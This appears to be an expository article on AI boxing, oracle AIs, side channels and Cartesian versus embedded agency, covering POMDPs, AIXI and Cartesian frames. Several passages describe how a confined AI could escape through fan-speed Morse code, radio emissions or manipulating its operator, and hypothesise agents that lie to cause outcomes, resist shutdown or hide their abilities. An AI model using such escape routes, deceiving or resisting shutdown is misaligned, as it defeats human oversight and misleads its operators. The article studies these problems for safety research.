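# An AI's intended outputs and the boundary between agent and environment in AGI safety

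## Intended and unintended ways for an AI to affect the world

An AI system can affect the world through outputs its designers intended, such as text on a screen, a blueprint for an engineer or a command to another program. It can also have effects they did not intend, because it runs on a computer that warms the air around it, gives off radio noise and occasionally makes memory errors. Both kinds of effect matter in AGI safety, the field that studies how to build artificial general intelligence (AI with at least the breadth of human intellectual ability) without causing a catastrophe. Several writers in the field argue that the intended outputs are harder to make safe. Others disagree, and much of the dispute is about how far to trust a simple model that draws a clear boundary between an agent and the world.

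### The interaction loop

In AI research, "agent" usually means anything that takes in information and chooses actions in response. The agent's environment is everything else. The two interact in a loop. The agent acts, the environment changes and returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action. For a chess program, the observation is the opponent's latest move and the action is the reply. Many versions of the loop add a reward, a number that arrives with each observation and that the agent should maximize over time.

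Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the loop with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei learns about the game only from the screen and changes it only with the controller. To him, the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He may be unsure which game he is playing, and he may press a button to find out. But he never has to think about himself, because he is outside the game and no monster in it can damage his brain or change what he wants.

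The screen and the controller mark a Cartesian boundary, an assumed line between an agent and its environment that only defined observations and actions can cross. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two examples of events that break this rule. The first is eating a psychedelic mushroom. The mushroom's taste is an ordinary observation, but the drug also changes how the person thinks about all later observations, and the Cartesian model does not include this second effect. The second is an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. If the world fit the model exactly, the anvil could give the agent an alarming observation but could not damage it.

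The name comes from René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that mind and body are distinct things that can act on each other but can each exist alone. AI researchers use the name for a similar division without adopting his metaphysics. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies it to the division in present-day software between a language model and the program that carries out the model's commands, and disclaims any thesis about minds.

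This model is also commonly called "dualistic." *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines it by two conditions. The agent can affect the environment only through its actions, and the environment receives no other information about the agent. The second condition means that nothing in the environment can inspect the agent's source code, measure how long it took to decide, or predict its next move from a copy of it.

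No physical machine meets these conditions. A human being is one particular collection of atoms within the universe, and so is a computer, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in LessWrong's wiki entry *Cartesian agent*. Demski and Garrabrant give Alexei a counterpart, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning one treated as a physical part of the world it acts on, with no fixed boundary around it. An anvil could harm her, and so could a botched attempt to improve her own mind.

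The Cartesian model therefore has two distinct uses. A theorist can use it as a simplification to work out what good decisions look like, then ask what goes wrong when the simplification fails. An engineer can use it as a target, building walls around an embedded machine until the model is close enough to true for practical purposes.

### A question-answering machine in a sealed room

Suppose a computer sits in a locked room with no network connection. An operator outside types questions on a keyboard wired into the room, and the computer's answers appear on a single screen behind a window. The operators have also loaded reference documents onto the computer. They want it to help with a task such as designing a new drug.

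The screen is the machine's intended output channel, the route by which its designers mean it to affect the world. "Intended" describes the route, not the results, so harm can still come through this channel. This happens if the machine displays a wrong dose and the operator believes it, or if it gives an accurate answer that leads the reader to do something foolish.

Boxing means isolating a system so that it can affect the world only through its intended output channel. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a post from a 2022 research programme for alignment researchers, defines a box as a collection of failsafes that confine a system. This includes the empty collection, called the "trivial box", which is the case of an AI with unrestricted access to the Internet. By this definition, boxing is a matter of degree. A sealed room has more failsafes than an office computer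 with its network cable unplugged, and fewer than a room with shielded walls and its own generator.

An oracle is a system whose only intended output is answers to questions. The machine in the room is a boxed oracle, but a system can have either property without the other. A chatbot that runs on an ordinary web server and only replies to its users is an oracle but is hardly boxed. A program that plays games against itself on an isolated computer is boxed but isn't an oracle, because nobody asks it anything.

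A side channel is an unintended route for information or influence between a computation and the world. It is inward if it gives the computation information about the world, and outward if it carries information or influence from the computation to the world. The term comes from computer security, where the typical case is a spy outside a machine trying to learn a secret inside it. *Side-channels*, a blog post about confining AI, lists some of the spy's tools, including a very accurate clock, a sensitive microphone and measurements of magnetic fields. A running computer affects its surroundings in ways that all of these can detect, and distance only partly protects the secret.

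When the box contains an AI, the attacker may also be the program inside. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* imagines a system that uses its circuits to send radio waves, or varies the speed of its cooling fan to send messages in Morse code. Information can also leak into the box. A known example is Spectre, a family of processor flaws that commenters raised under *Side-channels*. Code that a browser was supposed to isolate inside a web page could use precise timing to work out data held elsewhere in the browser's memory, possibly including data from other websites.

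The table sorts one case of each kind from the sealed room.

| | Intended route | Unintended route |
|---|---|---|
| Inward (from the world to the computation) | The operator types a question about a drug. | The program times its own steps and infers from the delays what other software the computer is running. |
| Outward (from the computation to the world) | The answer appears on the screen. | The program varies its workload, the fan speeds up and slows down, and a microphone in the corridor records the pattern. |

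The inward row belongs in an account of how an AI affects the world because what a program can achieve with its outputs depends on the information it has. It needs some knowledge of readers to write a message that exploits their weaknesses, and some knowledge of the building to plan a way to exploit its wiring. For this reason, *Side-channels* argues that it is worth controlling what a narrow system can learn about subjects such as human psychology or virology. In the sealed room, however, the program may already have received that knowledge through the intended inward route. If the reference library includes psychology textbooks, blocking the program's access to a clock does not prevent it from learning psychology.

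An outward side channel needs a receiver. The hum of a fan, for example, has very little effect on the world until a device or a person detects it and responds to its pattern. The screen, the intended output channel, already has a receiver in the operator, who asked the question, wants the answer and is ready to act on it.

Side channels exist even when no one plans to use them, so the unintended column covers accidents as well as escapes. Any computer's fan gets louder under load, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory without any sender. The flipped bit changes the computation but gives it almost no information, so influence and information are separable.

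Intended and unintended channels can also share the same equipment. An operator who reads an answer on the screen also sees how long the machine took to produce it. *Side-channels* notes that timing information spreads as far as the outputs themselves do. The delay is therefore an outward side channel carried by the intended one, and thicker walls would not remove it. The operators would have to release every answer after the same fixed wait, or at times unrelated to the computation.

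### Two engineering questions

The first question the table raises for a builder is whether engineers can close every route except the screen, which depends on hardware, software isolation and physics. They have to find the other routes and then block them or make them too weak to matter.

The second question is whether the answers on the screen are safe to use if the walls confine the AI. Confinement doesn't settle this, because even a perfectly sealed room delivers exactly the answers the machine computes, and the operators then take those answers into the outside world themselves.

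Arbital's *AI boxing* makes a similar division. One part of the theory concerns sandboxes, computers and simulated environments with no usable causal route to the outside. Another concerns how a system might exploit the remaining limited channels, especially to manipulate its human operators. Another possibility is to design the system's preferences so that it has no incentive to get out or influence anyone.

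The first question has a trivial answer if the operators are willing to give up the screen. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the option of burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. That AI would be safe but useless, because people build such a machine to get something from it, which has to come out by some route.

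The same page describes an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, in the hope that new technology will result. If the technology is beyond what people could invent unaided, Alice will end up taking many steps that she does not fully understand, and she will in effect be the AI's arms and legs. The page's conclusion is that any channel wide enough to be useful gives up the safety that the box provided. This depends on Alice being unable to check what she receives. It applies less to a question such as "what are the prime factors of this number?", where she can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. The two sides disagree partly about whether enough valuable questions are like that one.

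### Early proposals for boxes and oracles

The idea of confining a powerful AI and using only its results came before any system that would need such confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In his thought experiment, you are locked in your house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year for you is about half a minute for them. Given some years of your own time, he thought, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

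The prisoner in this story gets out through the advice, not by picking the lock or tapping on the pipes, so the story bears much more on the second engineering question than on the first. The analogy also assumes, without arguing for it, that an AI would have something like a human prisoner's wish to leave.

Yudkowsky later tried a version of this with people. He played the AI in a text chat and another person played the gatekeeper, who bet 20 dollars that Yudkowsky could not talk his way out. Yudkowsky staked nothing. By his account in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, he won without tricks such as offering a bribe. This is weak evidence about AI, since it comes from a role-play between two people and the conversation was private. It did make the operator a standard part of the discussion, because containment depends on the judgement of anyone who can let the AI out.

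The name "Oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The idea's first long treatment in an academic journal was *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Bostrom and his two coauthors turned to oracles because the general problem of controlling a superintelligent system had proved considerably harder than expected, and an oracle looked like a narrower case. The paper sketches an architecture for an oracle and examines methods of control, including physical security, limits on which questions to ask, and "utility indifference", which means designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing from causing or preventing a chosen event. It also considers what happens if the oracle manipulates the people who question it. The paper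 reports considerable challenges even in this narrow case.

Few developers now work the way these proposals imagined. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* calls the old debate quaint, because companies connect their systems to the Internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email. The intended output channel of such a system includes tool calls, which are commands that software carries out for the model, often before anyone has read them. The sealed room is still worth studying because it is the easy case, in which the only output is text and a person reads it before anything else happens. If that text can do serious harm even there, then systems with wider output channels have the same problem and additional ones.

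## The Cartesian model of an agent and its limits

The builders of the sealed room want its computer to receive typed questions, display answers and affect the world in no other way. Decision theory's standard mathematical model of such a machine is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that acts on an environment it can't see completely.

### The decision process, symbol by symbol

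A POMDP has seven parts, $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$.

- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. For the sealed room, it includes what the operator believes about a drug and which chemicals the laboratory next door has in stock.
- $A$ is the set of actions, which here means every text the screen can display.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ if it was in state $s$ and the agent took action $a$.
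- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of observations, here every text the operator can type.
- $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when the environment is in state $s'$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

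Because the agent never sees the state itself, it keeps a belief (a probability for every possible state) and updates it after each observation. It aims to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the discounted total of its rewards.

The agent affects the state only through the action $a$ in $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Its beliefs, reasoning, computation time and electricity use do not appear in that term. If two programs display the same text in the same state, they have the same effects in the model, even if one looked the answer up in a table and the other planned ten years ahead.

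The model therefore has no separate symbol for an outward side channel, such as the noise of the fan. An engineer who knows about the fan can add "run the fan fast" to $A$, but this works only for side channels someone has thought of. The model also omits inward effects on the agent's reasoning, like those of the psychedelic mushroom, because no term lets the environment change the agent's rule for turning observations into actions.

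### AIXI

AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, takes the separation to an extreme. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it serves as a hypothesis about the environment. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$ and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would print exactly a given sequence of observations and rewards, so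 a program that contradicts what the agent has already seen contributes nothing.

The square bracket contains the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums describe how AIXI plans. It considers an action, averages over the observations and rewards that could follow, assumes it will then take the best next action, and repeats this through step $m$.

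AIXI needs no prior knowledge of its particular environment. Demski and Garrabrant note that, under some assumptions, it can be shown to do reasonably well in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a program could simulate. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no program can run it exactly, and none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that selects its actions. AIXI's formula reflects this assumption, since each hypothesis $q$ receives only the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$ from the agent.

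### Cartesian world models

A POMDP gives few details about the inside of the agent. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a post on how an agent might represent itself and its surroundings, removes the reward and the discount factor from the POMDP and adds a set of internal states, which could be memories or interpretations of what the agent has seen. The resulting Cartesian world model has seven components: environmental states $E$, observations $O$, internal states $I$, actions $A$, and three maps called observe, orient and execute. A fourth map, decide, is the agent's own rule for choosing actions.

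| Map | What it takes in | What it gives | In the sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Environmental state | Observation | The operator's question reaches the program. |
| Orient | Observation and old internal state | New internal state | The program interprets the question and stores it. |
| Decide | Internal state | Action | The program selects an answer. |
| Execute | Environmental state and action | New environmental state | The screen shows the answer and the world responds. |

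One can rewrite any POMDP as a Cartesian world model with a suitable utility function, a rule that scores how good something is. The reverse does not always work, because an agent in a POMDP chooses actions based on its beliefs, of which infinitely many are possible, whereas a Cartesian world model can have a finite set of internal states. The post calls this mismatch "basically a technicality".

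The more useful addition is a classification of what an agent could value. Environmental states, observations, internal states and actions are the consequential components, because they depend on what follows from the agent's actions. The four maps are the structural components, because they depend on how the agent is built. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values environmental states. An agent that wants to live in a perfect virtual reality values observations. An agent that wants only to feel happy values internal states. The post's "twitch-bot" values the action of twitching, regardless of what it leads to.

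Suppose the operator asks whether a compound damages the liver, and the correct answer is "yes". One agent values giving a correct answer. Its utility is 1 if the displayed text correctly answers the question in its memory, and 0 otherwise. Another agent values an effect of the answer, and its utility is 1 if the laboratory then tests the compound. Suppose the laboratory will test it with probability 0.1 after a "yes" and 0.8 after a "no".

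| Answer displayed | Utility for the agent that values correctness | Expected utility for the agent that values the test |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (true) | 1 | 0.1 |
| "No" (false) | 0 | 0.8 |

The agent tells the truth if it values correctness but lies if it values the test being run. A description of the channel would not distinguish the two kinds of agent, because they have the same screen, permitted texts and execute map. Questions about harmless compounds would not distinguish them either, because "no" would be both the correct answer and the one more likely to lead to a test.

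An agent that values correct answers isn't automatically safe. If it values all its future correct answers, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't answer questions while it is off. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* therefore suggests that safe agents may need to be myopic, meaning they never give up reward now for reward later. Under the strictest version of myopia, the agent gives weight only to the current step.

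The post also separates three ways of reasoning. An agent that reasons consequentially predicts what each available action would lead to and picks the action with the best prospects. An agent that reasons structurally evaluates whole decide functions and acts out the best one:

$$\text{decide}^* = \arg\max_{\text{decide}} U(C + \text{decide})$$

Here $C$ is the seven-part world model and $U$ assigns a value to the model together with a particular decide function. Suppose both kinds of agent want a human overseer's approval. The consequential reasoner might display a moving speech about being conscious and deserving approval if it predicts the speech will win approval. The structural reasoner looks for the decision rule the overseer would rate most highly, and an overseer would rate an openly manipulative rule poorly. But a rule that only looked safe could still get a high rating.

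Another, less obvious problem with structural reasoning is that the agent could gain by hiding its abilities. The agent scores a whole question-answering rule by averaging over the questions it expects to receive, and people choose their questions partly based on how well it answers. A system that seems able to handle only easy questions will mostly receive easy questions, which raises its average. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* calls this the "input distribution problem" and says it becomes a safety problem only if the agent thinks its reasoning also controls what other instances of it do. The incentive works entirely through displayed answers and typed questions, so it requires no side channel.

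The proposed remedy is conditional reasoning, in which an agent uses its situation to select a utility function and then acts on it. When a question about the liver arrives, the agent adopts the goal of answering it correctly and treats the question as a fixed fact that it could not have influenced. The post favors this design but also gives a reason to doubt it. A rule that assigns each question a utility function over answers contains the same numbers as a single utility function over question-answer pairs, and if the two are mathematically equivalent, it is unclear how the conditional version could be safer.

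It is also hard to tell from training what a system values, because developers reward behavior, and different values can produce the same behavior. Rewarding a system for approved answers, for example, does not show whether it values giving such answers or creating circumstances in which its answers win approval.

### A robust boundary as a design target

The classification suggests a design in which an agent cares about what it sends through the boundary but not about what happens afterwards. Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) outlines a plan that starts from a similar idea. "Prosaic" alignment means making AI safe within current machine learning methods. The plan's first step is to describe a simple class of agents that are capable but never have a reason to deceive anyone. Hubinger's best guess was a myopic agent, which cares only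 about its next action. Developers would then need a way to check that a system belongs to this class and a training method that keeps it there.

In the comments, Hubinger narrowed his guess to agents whose objective concerns only "their action through a Cartesian boundary". His main example was an agent that tries to produce the same output as HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a human answers questions with help from copies of the same arrangement. Running HCH directly would take far too much computation. The agent could use all its intelligence to work out what HCH would say, but its goal would be to match that output.

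Yudkowsky asked in reply what a "robust" Cartesian boundary was, and why it would stop an agent from trying to get more computing power to imitate better. Hubinger said a boundary is robust if the agent keeps essentially the same concept of its actions and observations no matter what further true facts it learns about the world. For example, if an agent with a robust boundary learned that its screen is an array of pixels controlled by a chip, it would not start to count "take over the chip" as a way of displaying an answer.

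Hubinger agreed that the boundary alone does not prevent a search for more computing power, but he thought an objective defined over actions does. He cited a proof by alignment researcher Alex Turner about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with many different goals to seek the same useful things, such as power and resources. Hubinger said the proof shows that this tendency disappears when objectives concern histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world.

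He also accepted that some loopholes remain. The agent might build other agents that don't share its limits, or coordinate with distant agents that reason as it does. As a proof of concept, he pointed to LCDT, a decision theory under which an agent assumes that its actions cannot influence any other agent. Joe Collman, another commenter, doubted that such an agent could do useful work. To imitate HCH, it might have to simulate something that counts as an agent, and it would then assume that adjusting the simulation could not affect that agent.

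The longest dispute was about capability. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that designs a nanosystem, a molecular machine that has to work over hours and days. He argued that such a design needs foresight however the program works internally, because foresight is part of the problem the program solves. The commenter TekhneMakre summarized this, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, as a kind of conservation law under which a plan that brings about particular distant consequences must come from reasoning about distant consequences.

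Hubinger accepted the law but said it didn't count against him, because his agent would reason about the far future but care only whether its present output matched the target. The commenter dxu, who was trying to represent Yudkowsky's position, replied that an accurate imitation will reproduce any deception in the process it imitates, while one too inaccurate to do that will probably also lose the planning that made the process useful. Hubinger proposed imitating only processes that would not deceive. Much of the difficulty then lies in finding a process that is both trustworthy and powerful enough. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but not capable enough, and suggested more powerful objectives that build on it.

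The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why training a system to imitate HCH wouldn't give it HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a system with some other goal that happened to correlate with good imitation. Checking the system was meant to prevent this, and he expected the checking to be the hardest part of the plan.

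The exchange contains arguments but no experiments, and Hubinger called his post a quick sketch. The disagreement is about whether training can produce a system that understands distant consequences without coming to value any of them. If it can, the boundary would be useful because it would keep the agent's goal limited to its output, although that output could still have distant effects. Steven Byrnes made a related attempt to describe a system that doesn't aim to affect the world. His term "within-universe processing" refers to computation in which no step is included for its anticipated effects outside the algorithm.

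### The embedded-agency objection

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* lists "Cartesian boundaries are not real" among the problems with its approach. The boundaries are part of a description of the world, and an intelligent system might notice this. It could then start treating "become a different type of agent" as an available action, or thinking of itself as the entire universe. An agent that valued only its own decision rule would then in effect value the state of the whole environment and lose its safety advantage.

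Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as made of the same stuff as its surroundings, as Emmy is. It also has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, and can reason about and improve itself. These features are connected. For example, a large enough environment could contain an exact copy of the agent, which would make the same choice. In POMDP notation, the agent's decision would then enter $T$ twice, once explicitly as $a$ and once within the state $s$.

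Size also limits what the agent can know. A complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as large as the agent itself. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules out those that don't fit the evidence, but an embedded agent cannot hold even one such hypothesis.

An agent that knows its own program can have trouble comparing its options. Suppose an agent cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In a POMDP, it compares the two actions, because $a$ can take either value. An embedded agent's choice is part of the world it reasons about, and it may be able to predict that choice from its own program. If it is certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, so calculating what it should expect given that it takes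 the five means dividing zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent reasoning by logical proof can take a five-dollar bill when it could have taken a ten. Their agent searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it proves that the five would pay more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent found a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0 dollars", it would take the five. The sentence would then be true, because the agent would get 5 dollars and because in logic an "if" statement about something that doesn't happen counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore guarantee that it is true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a sentence would guarantee its truth, one can prove the sentence. With enough search time, the agent finds such a proof and takes the five.

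The standard example of the objection is AIXI's own destruction. Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI and stands under an anvil. Each hypothesis in the formula is a program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI can represent a world in which it releases the anvil and then never gets a reward again. It can't represent the explanation a human would give, that the anvil crushes the machine running the calculation, because the calculation is not part of any environment it considers.

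*The Problem with AIXI* calls this "immortalism" and lists it as one of three signs that AIXI is Cartesian, along with preference solipsism (caring only about its own inputs) and a lack of self-improvement. The post argues that the method of prediction behind AIXI is an unsuitable foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable.

Researchers disagree about how serious the failure is. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, one reader imagined an AIXI agent spread over several machines in different places. If the agent lost one machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, and it could learn from such losses to avoid losing the rest. Another reply is that no learner, human or artificial, knows that anvils are dangerous before it has relevant evidence. Both replies depend on the agent surviving long enough to collect that evidence.

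*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a more technical reply. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to possible next percepts (each an observation with its reward) can add up to less than 1. If it gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other possible percept 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. The paper interprets the missing amount as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. It also proves that, for a reward-maximizing agent, death defined this way is equivalent to a permanent state with zero reward.

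If all possible rewards lie between −1 and 0, death is the best available result because it counts as zero reward, and a version of AIXI that knows its true environment will seek it. AIXI can therefore represent the end of its experience as a number and act on it. This leaves out non-fatal injury, such as a blow that damages part of the agent's memory and worsens its judgement.

Embeddedness also causes difficulties when several agents share a world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so when two AIXI agents interact, neither one's hypotheses include its true environment.

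Wyeth and Hutter investigated the simplest repair, an agent they call "joint AIXI" that predicts its actions and percepts together, as one sequence that follows a single set of rules. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that in a trivial environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero for some sequences of actions, while for ordinary AIXI it never falls below a fixed positive level.

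That result concerns action sequences chosen by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce them itself. They also proved that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn deterministic environments. But they prefer reflective AIXI, which uses a special randomizing device to reason about agents as powerful as itself. This removes the gap between the agent and the environments it considers, although reflective AIXI still requires unlimited computation. These results repair parts of the Cartesian model, but none gives a theory of a limited machine that can be damaged, altered and copied.

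### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's own proposal keeps a division between agent and environment but no longer treats it as a basic feature of the world. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a frame is one way of dividing up a set of possible worlds, each a complete history. It consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that takes one option from each and returns a world. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* writes this as a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$ with $\cdot : A \times E \to W$, where $W$ is the set of worlds.

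Suppose an operator asks the machine in the sealed room whether the laboratory should make a certain compound. The machine can answer "yes" or "no", and the operator can obey or ignore the answer. If the operator ignores it, the laboratory keeps to its existing plan not to make the compound.

| | Operator obeys | Operator ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | $w_1$: the screen shows "yes" and the laboratory makes the compound. | $w_2$: the screen shows "yes" and the laboratory does not make it. |
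| Answer "no" | $w_3$: the screen shows "no" and the laboratory does not make it. | $w_4$: the screen shows "no" and the laboratory does not make it. |

Frames have no built-in outputs, so one works out which facts the agent can force to be true. An agent can ensure a fact if at least one row contains only worlds where the fact holds, and can prevent it if at least one row contains no such worlds. It controls the fact if it can do both. The machine controls whether the screen shows "yes", since the "yes" row makes this certain and the "no" row rules it out. It does not control whether the laboratory makes the compound. It can prevent this by answering "no", but it cannot ensure it, because the operator might ignore a "yes".

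If the operator always obeys, the right-hand column disappears. The "yes" row then contains only $w_1$ and the "no" row only $w_3$, so the machine controls whether the laboratory makes the compound. The machine has the same screen and the same two possible answers as before, and only the operator's behavior has changed.

The same four worlds also fit into other frames. Swapping the table's rows and columns makes the operator the agent and the machine part of the environment. The operator can prevent the compound by ignoring the machine, but can't ensure it. Another frame treats the machine and the operator as a single agent with four options, in an environment that doesn't vary. This agent controls everything in the table. Someone watching from the corridor controls nothing, so their frame has one row and four columns.

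If the machine learns which kind of operator is on duty before it answers, its frame gains two more rows: "answer yes only to an operator who will obey" and "answer no only to an operator who will obey". In Garrabrant's terms, the operator's attitude is now observable, because the machine can make its answer depend on that attitude. He proves that an agent cannot observe something it also controls, except in degenerate cases.

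All these frames describe the same worlds correctly, so the mathematics doesn't determine a single true boundary. Garrabrant sees this as an advantage. A person's output might be the movement of their mouth or the words they speak, and a theory of what an agent can make happen depends less on which of these we count as the output. Similarly, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* draws a line inside a language-model agent that is one of several possible boundaries.

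Frames can also include worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. If we add a column to the original table for a power cut that destroys the machine before anyone asks a question, both rows lead to the same world in that column. The machine then no longer strictly controls anything, because neither answer affects what happens there. It can still ensure that, if there is no power cut, the screen shows "yes". AIXI's formula has no equally direct way to describe an absent agent.

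Frames also don't explain how choice arises in a machine that follows the laws of physics, because they take the agent's freedom to choose as their starting point. They describe what an agent could do but don't predict what it will do.

### Boundaries as physical things

The AI researcher Andrew Critch treats boundaries as real features of the world, such as a cell membrane, a fence around a yard or a national border. On his definition, a living system has an inside, which he calls its viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the inside from everything else. Because the separation only has to be approximate, a boundary that leaks is weaker but still real. Active features of the boundary carry influence outward and passive features carry it inward. The boundary and the viscera together make decisions that maintain this arrangement. In the sealed room, the screen would be an active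 feature and the keyboard a passive one. However, the operators maintain the walls, so the machine arguably fails the last condition and the room is a boundary that other people impose on it.

### What happens after an action

A POMDP represents the intended output channel by the set $A$. A designer can define this set precisely, for instance as every text of up to 1,000 characters on one screen. The set will include a text that gives the correct dose of a drug and another that gives a fatal dose. The difference in their consequences appears only in $T$, which describes how the world changes after each output.

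In the sealed room, $T$ includes how the operator reads the answer, whether they trust it, whom they call, what the laboratory does and how the compound behaves in a patient's body. The model reduces all of this to one probability for each possible result. Execute, the corresponding map in a Cartesian world model, does the same. Neither represents how the probability arises or which of those steps a person could check.

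Limiting the machine's actions to "yes" and "no" would rule out persuasive essays and hidden code. But if the operator always obeys, one "yes" is enough to make the laboratory produce the compound. The designers would need to know what the compound does to judge whether that answer was safe to display, and they may have built the machine to find that out.

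## How far the boundary can be enforced

Whether engineers can close every route except the screen depends on whether information is flowing in or out. In *Side-channels* (2022), the researcher known as davidad accepts that a running computer inevitably leaks information, but argues that developers can stop a program inside it from learning about the outside world. With enough care, they could train a system for a particular task and be confident that it had learned no virology or human psychology.

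### Attackers inside and outside a computation

The argument has four cases, based on the attacker's location and goal. An outside attacker might be a thief with a screwdriver. An inside attacker is the program itself, or a part of it that pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

| | Wants to influence the other side | Wants to learn about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker outside the computation | Can open the computer and change what is in its memory. | Can measure anything the computer gives off. |
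| Attacker inside the computation | Can change the output, or perhaps how hard the output is to compute. | Has only the inputs and whatever follows from them. |

The outside attacker can use any physical mechanism, including electrodes attached to the wires between the memory and the processor. The inside attacker has far fewer options, because davidad treats it as part of a pure mathematical function. The same function could run in Tokyo or on a planet around another star, and every step would be the same, so the attacker can't tell from the steps where it is. At most, it could learn that the computer running it has a certain amount of computing power, and davidad was not confident about even that.

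This description treats the system as a mathematical function, so it leaves out the outward side channels of a real machine, such as its fan. The argument is much stronger for the bottom right cell of the table, where the attacker is trying to learn.

### Why a correct computation cannot depend on its surroundings

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Let $x$ be everything the developers give the computer, including the program, the data and any settings, and let $w$ be everything else about the world. If the computer works correctly, its output is $y = f(x)$, which does not depend on $w$.

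Suppose two laboratories run the same program on the same data, and there is an influenza outbreak outside one of them. Both computers go through the same intermediate values in the same order and produce the same output. If the program in the first laboratory could detect the outbreak, some value in its memory would have to differ from the corresponding value in the second, and none does. In the notation of information theory,

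$$I(Y; W \mid X) = 0,$$

which means that someone who already knows the input learns nothing more about the world from the output. More intelligence wouldn't help the program, because a more intelligent program is still a function of its input.

This reasoning does not rule out leaks from the computation into the world. Nothing in $y = f(x)$ limits what the machine does physically while it calculates $y$. A deterministic program can still produce a repeatable pattern of heat and noise. To keep the world out of the computation, engineers need the computer to calculate correctly, which computer makers already want. But preventing outward leaks would require them to control every physical quantity that any present or future detector might pick up.

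### The two conditions

Under the formula, facts about the world can affect the output only if they are in the input or the computer fails to calculate $f$ correctly. *Side-channels* has a condition for each case.

The first condition is that the training inputs reveal nothing particular about our world. They should be just as likely in an alternate universe where the AI's builders were octopus-like minds made of organosilicon, and where atoms followed the Bohr model, an early and now superseded picture of the atom. Bayes's rule shows why this would work:

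$$\frac{P(\text{our world} \mid x)}{P(\text{octopus world} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{our world})}{P(\text{octopus world})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{our world})}{P(x \mid \text{octopus world})}$$

If the inputs are equally likely in both worlds, the last fraction is 1, so seeing them does not change the odds.

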